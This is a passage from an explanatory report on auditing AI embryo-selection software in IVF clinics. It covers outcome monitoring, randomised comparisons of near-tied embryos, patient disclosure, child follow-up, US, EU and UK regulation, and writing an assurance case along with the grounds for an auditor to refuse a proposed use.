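If the true rate drops from 48 to 43 per cent, the clinic therefore has only about an even chance of detecting the drop within a year, because luck could push the observed rate either way. By then, about 20 patients will have missed a pregnancy. An 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop requires about 780 transfers, or nearly two years.

A fall may also have nothing to do with the software. Suppose younger patients have a 66 per cent pregnancy rate and older ones 30 per cent. If the share of older patients rises from 50 to 64 per cent, the overall rate drops from 48 to 43 per cent with no fault anywhere. The clinic can allow for this by giving each patient her own expected chance pᵢ, based on her age and history, and comparing the observed number of pregnancies O with the total:

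z = (O − Σpᵢ) / √(Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

A z of −2 means that the result is two standard errors below what these particular patients should have had.

Keeping a separate chart for each group makes false alarms more likely. If a clinic watches 20 independent charts, there is a 37 per cent chance at any given check that at least one will be more than two standard errors below its expected value, even if nothing is wrong. The clinic could examine the inputs and logs when a chart falls that far, and switch the scores off if it falls three standard errors below.

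Ten clinics that pool their results would reach 780 transfers in about ten weeks, plus the wait for the last pregnancy tests and scans. Pooling works well for detecting a fault in a new software version, which affects every clinic at once, but it can hide a fault at a single clinic. If one clinic's rate falls by five points and the other nine stay the same, the pooled rate falls by only half a point, so each clinic also needs its own chart.

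Monitoring earlier signals can reveal a problem months sooner. Suppose a clinic's blastocysts have an average image score of 6.5, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error of the average across 100 blastocysts is 0.15, so a half-point drift would be detectable after a few weeks. In practice it would take somewhat longer, because sibling embryos tend to have similar scores. The clinic can also check each month whether chromosomally normal embryos still score higher than abnormal ones.

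The European Medical Journal reports a system that uses timing data from more than 70,000 embryos to forecast a laboratory's blastocyst and implantation rates while embryos are still growing. Its AUC for predicting usable blastocysts was 0.787. A warning from such a system would point to a problem with the culture conditions or the incubators, which could help explain a fall in pregnancies that staff might otherwise blame on the selection software. It wouldn't show that the software was ranking embryos badly.

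### Randomising between equivalent embryos

Monitoring can show that results have changed, but not whether patients would have done better without the score. Showing that requires a comparison group, which is hard to find once every patient's embryos have scores. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine asks for randomised trials "or alternative methods" before clinics adopt AI. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) recommends continuous monitoring that draws on trials designed to keep running as treatments change.

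A clinic could build a small trial into ordinary care. When two embryologists who haven't seen the AI system's scores judge two of a patient's embryos equally good, and she has agreed beforehand, a computer randomly picks one for the first transfer and the other stays frozen. In the embryologists' judgement, she loses nothing by the random choice. Among these patients, the clinic then compares the pregnancy rate for those who received their higher-scoring embryo with the rate for those who received their lower-scoring one.

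The embryologists have to decide which embryos are tied, because if the clinic randomised only embryos with close scores, it would learn little about whether a large difference in score matters. Two embryos aren't tied if they differ in something the patient cares about, such as disease risk. The method covers only near-ties, but those are the cases in which staff are most likely to rely on the score to choose.

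Suppose a clinic does 400 transfers a year, a quarter of them involve a near-tie, and half of those patients consent to randomisation. That gives 50 randomised transfers a year. Detecting a difference between 53 and 43 per cent with 80 per cent power requires about 780 randomised transfers, which would take one clinic almost 16 years. Twenty such clinics could finish recruiting in about nine months.

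The data also remain useful after the software changes. The clinic can run a new version on the stored photographs and see which embryo in each pair it ranks higher. Because the clinic chose between the two at random, it can fairly compare transfers of the embryo the new version ranks higher with transfers of the other. *AI as an intervention* recommends a related approach, off-policy evaluation, which uses decisions made under an old rule to estimate how a new one would perform. No clinic appears to have published results from randomising near-ties between embryos.

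### What patients are told

In a statement quoted by Dawn, Koplin said that patients should know about the software and "should ideally be able to opt out". Koplin and colleagues consider several arguments against telling them: patients have already agreed to embryo selection, an embryologist usually still decides, and doctors don't disclose every conversation with a colleague that shaped their advice. They reply that some patients object to AI in particular, because of its possible bias, its opacity or its effects on society, and that reproduction is an unusually sensitive place to use it. Clinics should respect such an objection even if they think it mistaken, as doctors do when a competent Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion.

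This argument is convincing for image scores, because a patient who opts out gives up nothing that a trial has shown to be valuable. It is weaker where no embryologist is available to grade by hand, and Koplin and colleagues leave open whether clinics must keep manual grading available. Opting out of all software would be harder still, since the chromosome test also depends on it. A patient can refuse the test, but she can't have it done by eye instead. The consent form should therefore list each system and show which ones she can refuse.

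Patients seem to want this information. *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* cites a survey of 200 fertility patients in which 55 per cent supported AI in medicine but only 46 per cent trusted reproductive care that used it. Both groups in Webb and colleagues' interviews wanted full disclosure, and some patients asked to hear about known biases. The interview sample was small, and the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts.

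The law may require less disclosure. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, the EU's AI Act requires disclosure when a patient interacts directly with an AI system, which would not usually cover a score that only the embryologist sees. Italy requires disclosure whenever AI is used in a patient's care.

A useful explanation for patients covers what the software does, who makes the decision, what happens to embryos with low scores, who receives the images and what trials have found. It should also give each patient figures for her own age rather than one figure for everyone. A doctor at a Paris hospital told Dawn that the hospital's software would offer a 70 per cent probability that the recommended embryo has no genetic abnormality. Palmer and colleagues assumed in their simulated cycles that 59 per cent of blastocysts are normal for women under 35 and 19 per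 cent for women over 42. A flat 70 per cent would be a modest improvement for the first group and a very large one for the second.

### Following the children

Pregnancy charts can't reveal a harm that appears in childhood or later. Dirican describes a Belgian study of 1,072 children born from frozen embryos. Their health at birth and rate of malformations were similar to those of children born from fresh transfers. This result is reassuring about freezing, but the study didn't test selection by software. A group of that size would also include only about one child with an illness that affects 1 in 1,000.

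A follow-up study of selection would need to record several things at the time of transfer, because nobody could reconstruct them later:

- the chosen embryo's photographs, genetic data and scores, with the software versions and any polygenic weights
- the same data for its siblings, since a harmful preference shows up only in comparison with the embryos the clinic passed over
- who chose the embryo, for what reason, and whether chance decided between near-ties
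- the parents' ages, ancestry and health, and the methods of fertilisation, culture and freezing

Researchers would then add the child's sex, birth weight and any malformations, and later the child's growth, development and diagnoses. For polygenic selection, the follow-up would have to continue into middle age and include diseases that nobody selected against.

Comparing children born after selection by the software with naturally conceived children would mix the effects of selection with those of infertility and IVF. Children born after standard grading make a better comparison group, though their parents may differ from those who chose the software. The fairest comparison between higher-scoring and lower-scoring embryos would come from children whose embryos were chosen at random from those with nearly equal scores.

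No clinic could do this alone. As calculated earlier, detecting a doubling of an illness that affects 1 child in 1,000 requires about 23,500 children in each group. A clinic with 400 transfers a year and a 40 per cent live-birth rate would need almost 150 years to supply enough children for one group. Clinics and vendors would have to send their records to an independent registry that could outlast them. Parents would consent at the start, and the registry would need to ask the children for their own consent when they became adults.

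## What regulators require and how to write the case for use

A clinic has no legal right to look inside the vendor's model. Some regulators have that right, but each covers only part of a selection system. Before relying on a clearance or certificate, the auditor has to find out which part the regulator examined and what it asked to see.

### What the FDA cleared

Alife Health brought Embryo Predict to the US market through a procedure called 510(k), in which a company shows that its product is as safe and effective as one already on sale. The FDA's database entry, *510(k) Premarket Notification*, lists the application as received on 14 March 2025 and cleared on 15 May 2026. The comparison product was Eeva, whose maker asked the FDA in 2012 to classify it as a new type of device. Eeva monitors the first two days of development to predict whether an embryo will become a blastocyst, while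 Embryo Predict scores embryos that already are blastocysts. The FDA accepted that both have the same purpose, giving embryologists extra information, so Alife Health did not have to show that its score leads to more pregnancies.

The software is cleared only to analyse blastocysts on days 5 to 7, before biopsy and freezing, once an embryologist has found several of them suitable. Using the score to discard embryos or to replace the embryologist's assessment falls outside that use, and a clinic could not cite the clearance as evidence for doing either.

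The FDA summary also gives the pregnancy rates that Alife's announcement left out. In the LOTUS trial, 72.9 per cent of 133 patients became pregnant with Embryo Predict and 68.0 per cent of 150 without it, a difference of 4.9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −5.7 to 15.6). Alife could call this non-inferior because the trial's margin was 10 points. The iDAScore trial failed to show non-inferiority because its margin was 5 points and its interval reached −7.7. Exchanging the margins would have reversed both results. An auditor who reads "non-inferior" in a vendor's file should look up the margin first.

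Alife's second study, ROVER, created 1,257 imaginary patients from 438 embryos with known outcomes, matching the embryos by age group, race and chromosome testing. The software and five embryologists each picked one embryo per patient. The software's picks had led to pregnancy 62.3 per cent of the time and the embryologists' 61.0 per cent. But 62.6 per cent of all 438 embryos had led to pregnancy, so if each embryo appeared about equally often, choosing at random would have done just as well. The software's confidence interval is also too narrow, because it is as wide as 1,257 independent patients would give, but the average embryo was used for at least five patients.

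That result is hard to reconcile with the score's AUC of 0.72 to 0.73 on the LOTUS embryos. The score uses the woman's age as an input, which could help when the AUC compares embryos from different women, but not much within ROVER's age-matched groups. Age may not explain the whole gap, so the auditor should ask Alife to explain the difference.

The FDA's summary ends with two limits. The company did not test the device with embryologists of varied experience, so the results may not hold in community clinics, and the evidence "does not support improved clinical pregnancy outcomes" compared with standard care. A clinic therefore can't cite the clearance as evidence that the software will raise patients' chances of pregnancy.

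The summary lists the algorithm's reproducibility among the subjects that devices of this type must address, but it gives no figure for how much the score varies between two photographs of the same embryo. The FDA assessed the software at the lower of its two documentation levels, since it reserves the higher one for software whose failure could cause death or serious injury. The lower level is reasonable for a product that only advises, but it makes the clearance weak evidence about the code.

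After clearance, Alife has to report adverse events and keep records of design changes. LOTUS recorded no device-related adverse events, and routine reporting will probably find few, because nobody can tell when the software has ranked the better embryo second.

### Changes to the software after clearance

A company that wants to keep improving its model can ask the FDA to approve future changes in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will make and test each one, and the risks. The FDA's final guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that once the plan is approved, the company can make the covered changes without a new application for each.

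The FDA's entry for Embryo Predict shows that it has no such plan. Alife therefore has to submit a new application for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, but it can make smaller changes after documenting them internally. Alife makes the first judgement about which kind a change is. A clinic that wants to be told about the smaller changes has to require this in its contract. If a vendor does have a plan, the auditor should read it before accepting any promise that the clinic's version will stay fixed.

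### Genetic tests in the United States

The FDA has much less say over genetic scores. Most US embryo tests are laboratory-developed tests, which a laboratory designs and runs itself instead of buying as a kit. In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule that treated these tests as medical devices. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down on 31 March 2025, and FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025) restored the earlier wording that September. The agency estimated that losing the rule would forgo about $3.7 billion of benefits a year and save about $1.4 billion, though the ranges around these estimates are wide and overlap. A US laboratory can currently sell a polygenic score without first showing the FDA that it predicts disease. The ruling covered laboratories, so a company that sells ranking software but runs no laboratory shouldn't assume it is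 exempt.

Clinical laboratories answer instead to federal rules under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), which cover staff, quality control and proficiency testing. A CLIA certificate is evidence that a genetics laboratory runs its tests competently, but not that a polygenic score predicts anything. According to the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), CLIA does not cover the embryology laboratory, where staff biopsy the embryos and label the tubes. So no federal certificate covers the step at which someone could swap the invented patient's embryos C and D. Clinics that belong to the Society for Assisted Reproductive Technology must have an accredited embryology laboratory, but membership is voluntary. In May 1998, the American Board of Bioanalysis, which certifies laboratory directors, first petitioned a federal advisory committee to bring embryology work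 under CLIA.

### The European Union

EU law treats products that support conception as medical devices. Software that informs treatment decisions usually needs approval from a notified body, a private organisation that a member state authorises to assess products. The notified body reviews the technical file and clinical evidence before the maker can apply the CE mark. Embryo Predict has the mark under the EU's device regulation, and Alife Health said in May 2026 that the product was on sale in Europe, the UK and the US.

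The EU requires a public summary of clinical evidence only for implants and the highest-risk devices. An auditor in Europe may therefore learn more about an embryo-scoring system from the FDA's website than from any European source, if the system's European and American versions are the same.

A separate regulation covers diagnostic tests, including genetic ones. It lets a hospital laboratory that meets certain conditions make tests for its own use without review by a notified body. National law determines which embryo tests a clinic may offer.

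The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including data governance, logging and human oversight. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. The later date applies to medical devices that need a notified body, and so to most embryo software. A product already on sale by then must meet these duties only if its maker later changes the design significantly.

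These duties affect who can examine the system. Under the Act, a notified body can ask for the training data and, as a last resort, for the trained model and its parameters. National authorities can ask for source code on similar terms. The Act does not give these rights to clinics or private auditors. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices into a part of the Act where most of these duties would not apply directly, so an auditor should check the law again before 2028.

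### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates the software as a device and accepts many products with a CE mark. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) licenses the clinics and decides which embryo tests they may carry out.

The HFEA also rates optional add-ons by colour. Its *Time-lapse imaging and incubation* gives time-lapse incubators a black rating for improving the chance of a baby, whether an embryologist or an AI system analyses the images. Black means that, on balance, moderate or high-quality studies show no effect. Red, the worst rating, means possible harm or reduced effectiveness. The black rating covers time-lapse equipment, so it doesn't strictly apply to a score based on one microscope photograph. The HFEA's advisers discussed the iDAScore trial in October 2024, but the trial has not had the independent statistical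 review that the HFEA used for its 2023 ratings.

A black rating doesn't stop a clinic from selling the add-on. Mondaq's *House Of Lords Debate On Fertility Treatment Regulation* reports a June 2026 debate on the weakness of the HFEA's powers here, which it attributes partly to the lack of an explicit principle of patient protection in the 1990 Act. According to BioNews' *Guidelines breached by half of UK fertility clinics selling time-lapse imaging*, 48 per cent of clinics offering time-lapse imaging neither mentioned the ratings nor linked to them.

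The law is much stricter on polygenic selection. Peter Thompson, the HFEA's chief executive, explains in *PGT-P is not lawful in the UK, is not supported by evidence* that the Act allows embryo testing only for listed purposes. A clinic may test for a serious condition only when there is a particular risk of it, such as when a family carries a known variant. The HFEA's board confirmed in September 2025 that PGT-P doesn't qualify. The government took the same position that December in a parliamentary answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2025).

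Some patients have nevertheless obtained scores. In BioNews' *Why I think PGT-P should be legalised in the UK*, the founder of Avenues, a London clinic, describes two patients who requested their embryos' raw data from the laboratory that had tested the chromosomes. They sent the data to a US company, which returned polygenic scores. She argues that data-protection law gave them a right to the data and that the laboratory could not lawfully have refused.

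Thompson disagrees, saying that data which can't lawfully guide treatment in the UK isn't the patient's personal data, so patients have no automatic right to it. He adds that a clinician who acts on a preference based on PGT-P breaks the law wherever the analysis took place. His second point is firmer because the HFEA writes and enforces clinics' licence conditions, whereas data protection has its own regulator and courts, which might read the law differently.

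Enforcement is difficult in either case. Clinics already ask patients which embryo they prefer, and patients needn't give a reason. BioNews' *UK couples sending embryo data to USA for PGT-P* points out that the clinic may never learn that a request is based on a score. An auditor in the UK can at least check that the selection software has no field for polygenic scores, that staff haven't entered them as free text, and that the clinic has told staff what to do if a patient mentions one.

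### Who can ask for what

| | Who can demand evidence | Who can demand access to the inside | What falls between regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The FDA, for software sold as a device | The FDA, through its questions during review and its inspections | Polygenic scores from a laboratory's own test; biopsy and labelling; a clinic's own rule for merging results |
| European Union | Notified bodies and national authorities | The same bodies, with explicit rights to data and models under the AI Act from August 2028 | Scores that patients obtain abroad; the combined effect of separately approved parts |
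| United Kingdom | The MHRA for devices, the HFEA for clinics' practice | The MHRA, when it investigates a device | Prices and claims for add-ons; scores that patients obtain abroad |

No regulator in any of the three routinely tests the whole selection system in the clinic that uses it. The merging step is the least protected part, because a clinic can build it from approved products and a spreadsheet.

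### What the professional bodies say about PGT-P

Four professional bodies advise against clinical use. The European Society of Human Genetics (ESHG) called the practice unproven and unethical in a paper published online in December 2021, and the European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology (ESHRE) supported that position in 2022. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) said in 2024 that the tests were not yet appropriate for clinical use. ASRM reached the same view in January 2026. Thompson quotes it as saying that the tests should be used only in research overseen by an ethics board.

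The statements from ESHG, ESHRE and ACMG came too early to consider the two large sibling studies, which appeared in August and October 2025. ASRM issued its statement after both studies and still concluded that the evidence doesn't support the tests' accuracy, safety or clinical value. Its conclusion on accuracy seems too sweeping for the best disease scores, given the sibling results, but sibling data can't resolve the objections about safety and clinical value.

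BioNews' *PGT-P in the UK* criticises the HFEA's position, arguing that polygenic methods have advanced since Parliament last considered embryo testing and asking for a structured review of the evidence. It notes that the HFEA's advisers were at first cautious about PGT-A but in July 2023 rated it green for reducing miscarriage in most patients. A scheduled review would be useful whatever its result, but UK clinics must refuse PGT-P until the law changes, regardless of the evidence.

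### Paying for unproven add-ons in Britain and the Netherlands

Regulators' ratings may influence clinics less than the way patients pay. *AI Embryo Selection Keeps Failing Its Trials. British Clinics Sell It Anyway* (King's Global Affairs, 2026) summarises a study by van Blarikom and Perrotta, of King's College London and Queen Mary University of London, that compared how clinic websites, newspapers and professional publications in the two countries describe AI in IVF.

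Dutch basic insurance pays for the first three IVF cycles per ongoing pregnancy, at capped prices. Insured care must have proven effectiveness, so clinics may not charge patients for unproven add-ons. Most Dutch clinics write cautiously about AI, and many cite a large Dutch trial in which a time-lapse system and its selection software did not raise pregnancy rates. In Britain, patients paid privately for about three-quarters of cycles in 2023, and nobody regulates the prices. One group of clinics charges £995 a cycle for its own AI tool. Its evidence is a set of retrospective studies by its own staff, which show only a marginal gain. Most British clinic websites in the sample still displayed the HFEA's old rating of time-lapse imaging after the HFEA had downgraded it.

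The comparison can't prove that funding causes the difference, because the countries differ in other ways and the study analysed what people wrote rather than what happened to patients. Dutch clinics that belong to an international fertility network sound much like the British ones and call the Dutch system too rigid, which does suggest that money plays a part. Dutch success rates are no lower than Britain's.

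The summary's headline goes too far, because LOTUS met its own target, though a generous one. But it is true, as the text says, that no trial has shown AI selection doing better than embryologists. If the main benefit is saving staff time, as the iDAScore trial suggests, then the benefit goes to the clinic, and it is hard to see why the patient should pay extra. The auditor should compare the clinic's price list with the evidence. A clinic that charges separately for AI selection implies that it benefits the patient, and should be able to state that benefit explicitly and support it.

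### Writing an assurance case

No regulator examines the whole system in use, so the clinic itself has to argue that the system is acceptable for a stated use. That argument, written down with its evidence, is called an assurance case. Engineers have long written assurance cases for railways, aircraft and nuclear plants. The clinic or the vendor should write the case and the auditor should challenge it, because an auditor who writes it will be slow to find its faults.

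The case has five parts. The claim is a statement of what the system does, for whom and how well. The argument gives the reasons the claim would be true if the evidence is sound. The evidence is the tests, trials and records. The doubts are specific reasons why the claim might be false even though the evidence is genuine. The conditions of use are the limits that keep the remaining doubts tolerable.

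People most often leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. A vendor may report a high AUC on stored embryos and claim that patients will do no worse, without explaining why the AUC supports that claim. Writing down the missing step reveals the doubtful assumption that a score that separates successes from failures among stored embryos will also choose well among sibling embryos.

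If a case for use lists no doubts, usually nobody looked for any. For each doubt, the clinic needs to remove it with more evidence, set a condition that limits its consequences, or accept it openly and name the person who accepted it.

### AMLAS when the development records are missing

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is an established method for writing this kind of case. Researchers at the University of York published it in 2021. It divides the work into six stages, each with a template for the argument and a list of the records that should support it. The developer is meant to follow it while building the model and go back a stage when a test fails.

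An auditor who arrives later and can't see the development records can complete only some of the stages.

| AMLAS stage | What the developer should be able to show | What an outside auditor can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | What the model does within the larger system, and which safety requirements fall on it | Write this with the clinic |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable targets for performance and for coping with varied inputs | Write these with the clinic too |
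| 3. Data | Why the training data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Very little, beyond testing for differences between clinics, incubators and patient groups |
| 4. Learning | Why the developer chose this design, and how each version did in internal tests | Almost nothing |
| 5. Verification | Results on data that the development team never saw | Run new tests, and check any trials |
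| 6. Deployment | How the model behaves once installed, and what happens when it fails | Silent running, logs and planted faults |

The first two stages are hardly affected, because the clinic knows better than the vendor what it wants from the software. The auditor can do the last two better than the developer, having no stake in the result. The third and fourth mostly can't be done. Without them, an auditor who finds no fault can't say whether the design makes faults unlikely or the tests happened to miss them.

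The case should keep stages 3 and 4 as open doubts and list the missing records. Whether it is still strong enough to justify use depends on how much harm an undiscovered fault could do. Nobody should describe the case as AMLAS-compliant, because AMLAS has no version that skips the training data.

### One page for an image-ranking tool

The tool, the clinic and the figures in this example are invented. The vendor has refused to describe its training data. The clinic's claim is as follows.

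Using version 4.1 to choose the first embryo for transfer lowers the pregnancy rate from that transfer by less than 5 percentage points for patients under 42 who have no chromosome results and at least two blastocysts that an embryologist has approved. None of these patients loses an embryo because of its score.

A ranking tool can harm a patient in two main ways, by delaying the transfer of her better embryo or by causing her to lose one. A trial puts an upper limit on the first harm, and the clinic's procedures prevent the second. The remaining evidence is used to check that the trial's result applies to this clinic and that the ranking doesn't follow an obvious unwanted rule.

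| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt | Condition of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing by score costs fewer than 5 pregnancies per 100 first transfers | Randomised trial of version 4.1: 950 of 2,000 women pregnant with the score, 960 of 2,000 without; difference −0.5 points (−3.6 to 2.6) | No clinic in the trial used this make of incubator; the trial excluded chromosome-tested embryos | Don't use the score to choose between embryos that have tested normal |
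| The score works on this clinic's images | Silent running over 200 transfers: AUC 0.63 (0.55 to 0.71) | Too few transfers to detect a modest loss of accuracy | Go back to silent running after any change of camera or version |
| The score repeats | 300 pairs of photographs from 300 patients, every pair within 0.3 points; upper limit on failures 1.0% | Staff took all the photographs in one month | Treat embryos within 0.3 points as tied; repeat the test each year |
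| The ranking doesn't noticeably favour one sex | 1,220 sibling pairs of different sex from other clinics: male ranked first in 615, or 50.4% (47.6 to 53.2) | A smaller preference is possible, and so are unwanted criteria that nobody tested | The vendor supplies pooled figures every year |
| No embryo is lost because of its score | The software's account can't change an embryo's status; a trial discard of a fictitious embryo failed | Staff may be readier to discard an embryo with a low score | Hide the scores until staff have recorded which embryos to keep |

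The auditor could accept this case for version 4.1 for twelve months, with the laboratory director named as the person who accepted the unresolved doubts. The vendor's refusal to describe the training data is a weakness, but the trial tested the finished tool on patients, so the case doesn't depend on how the vendor built it. If the trial had tested version 3, the first row would fail, and the other four couldn't make up for it. A tool can give the same embryo the same score every time, favor neither sex and still select embryos less well than an embryologist.

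The page does not include a claim that patients will have more babies. To charge for the tool on that ground, the clinic would need to make that claim and have a trial that supports it.

### Why the page can't be stretched to autonomous genetic selection

Suppose the vendor adds genetic scores and proposes that the system order the tests, discard embryos and present the doctor with a single embryo, though no clinic is known to work this way. The vendor might still submit the same page, arguing that the new system is built around the ranking engine the auditor has already accepted.

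The trial would no longer cover the main danger, which is that the system discards normal embryos. The trial counted pregnancies from first transfers, among embryos that people had decided to keep. If the new system wrongly discarded 1 in every 100 normal embryos, most patients would still have another one to transfer, and the first-transfer pregnancy rate would hardly change. A clinic with 400 patients a year and three normal embryos per patient would lose 12 normal embryos a year without any sign of it in the results.

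The genetic scores add claims that the page has no evidence for. Pregnancy results can't confirm a forecast of heart disease at 60. The repeated photographs don't test whether the laboratory labelled the tubes correctly. The sex comparison covered only the image ranking, and a new rule for merging the scores could introduce a sex preference that the image score didn't have.

Testing each new part separately wouldn't fill the gap. If five steps each pass all of 300 random cases, each may still fail up to about 1 per cent of the time, so the chain could fail in up to 5 per cent of cases. That figure also wouldn't include faults that arise only when sound parts combine, such as the ranking rule that changes its first choice when someone adds a duplicate embryo. Testing the whole chain at once would catch some of these, but for most complete cases nobody knows which embryo the system should have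 chosen.

The last column of the table shows the largest loss. The first case was acceptable partly because an embryologist approved the embryos beforehand, staff decided what to keep without seeing the scores, and a wrongly ranked embryo stayed in the freezer. An autonomous system removes those conditions, so the doubts they limited become serious again. The clinic could tolerate the two missing AMLAS stages in a tool that only changes the order of the embryos, but the same stages would now be missing for a system that can destroy them.

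The law would also be an obstacle. Embryo Predict's clearance covers advice on embryos that an embryologist has already approved, so a similar product would need a new application before it could make the decision itself. The polygenic part would be unlawful in the UK, and ASRM's position would limit it to research in the US.

A vendor could argue for a more limited use, in which the system assembles the results, flags conflicts between them and proposes an order of transfer, while the clinic freezes every embryo that might be usable and a person approves each transfer. The evidence would then mostly need to show that the system reads and reports its inputs correctly, which an auditor can test.

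### Grounds for refusal

An auditor who can't refuse adds little protection, so the clinic and the auditor should agree on the grounds before the audit starts. Any of the following would justify refusing the proposed use:

- The use is unlawful where the clinic works, or it goes beyond the regulator's clearance and the clinic has no evidence of its own for the extra part.
- The software can discard an embryo, or release one for transfer, without a named person's approval.
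- The vendor can change the model without telling the clinic, or can't say which version its evidence comes from.
- The system fails a test with a known answer, such as returning a score for an empty well, and the vendor can neither explain nor correct the failure.
- A claim that the case depends on rests on a document that the vendor won't show to anyone, even under a confidentiality agreement.
- Nobody has written down what the patient wants the selection to achieve, and the system is choosing between aims on her behalf.

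An auditor can refuse part of a case. They might accept a tool for ranking but reject it as a cut-off, or accept the tool but reject the claim on the clinic's website that it raises the chance of a baby. The report should name the evidence that would reverse each refusal, so that the vendor knows what to produce and the next auditor can check whether it did. If the clinic goes ahead anyway, it should keep the refusal and its reasons for overruling it in the same file as the case, and disclose both to patients in the consent form.
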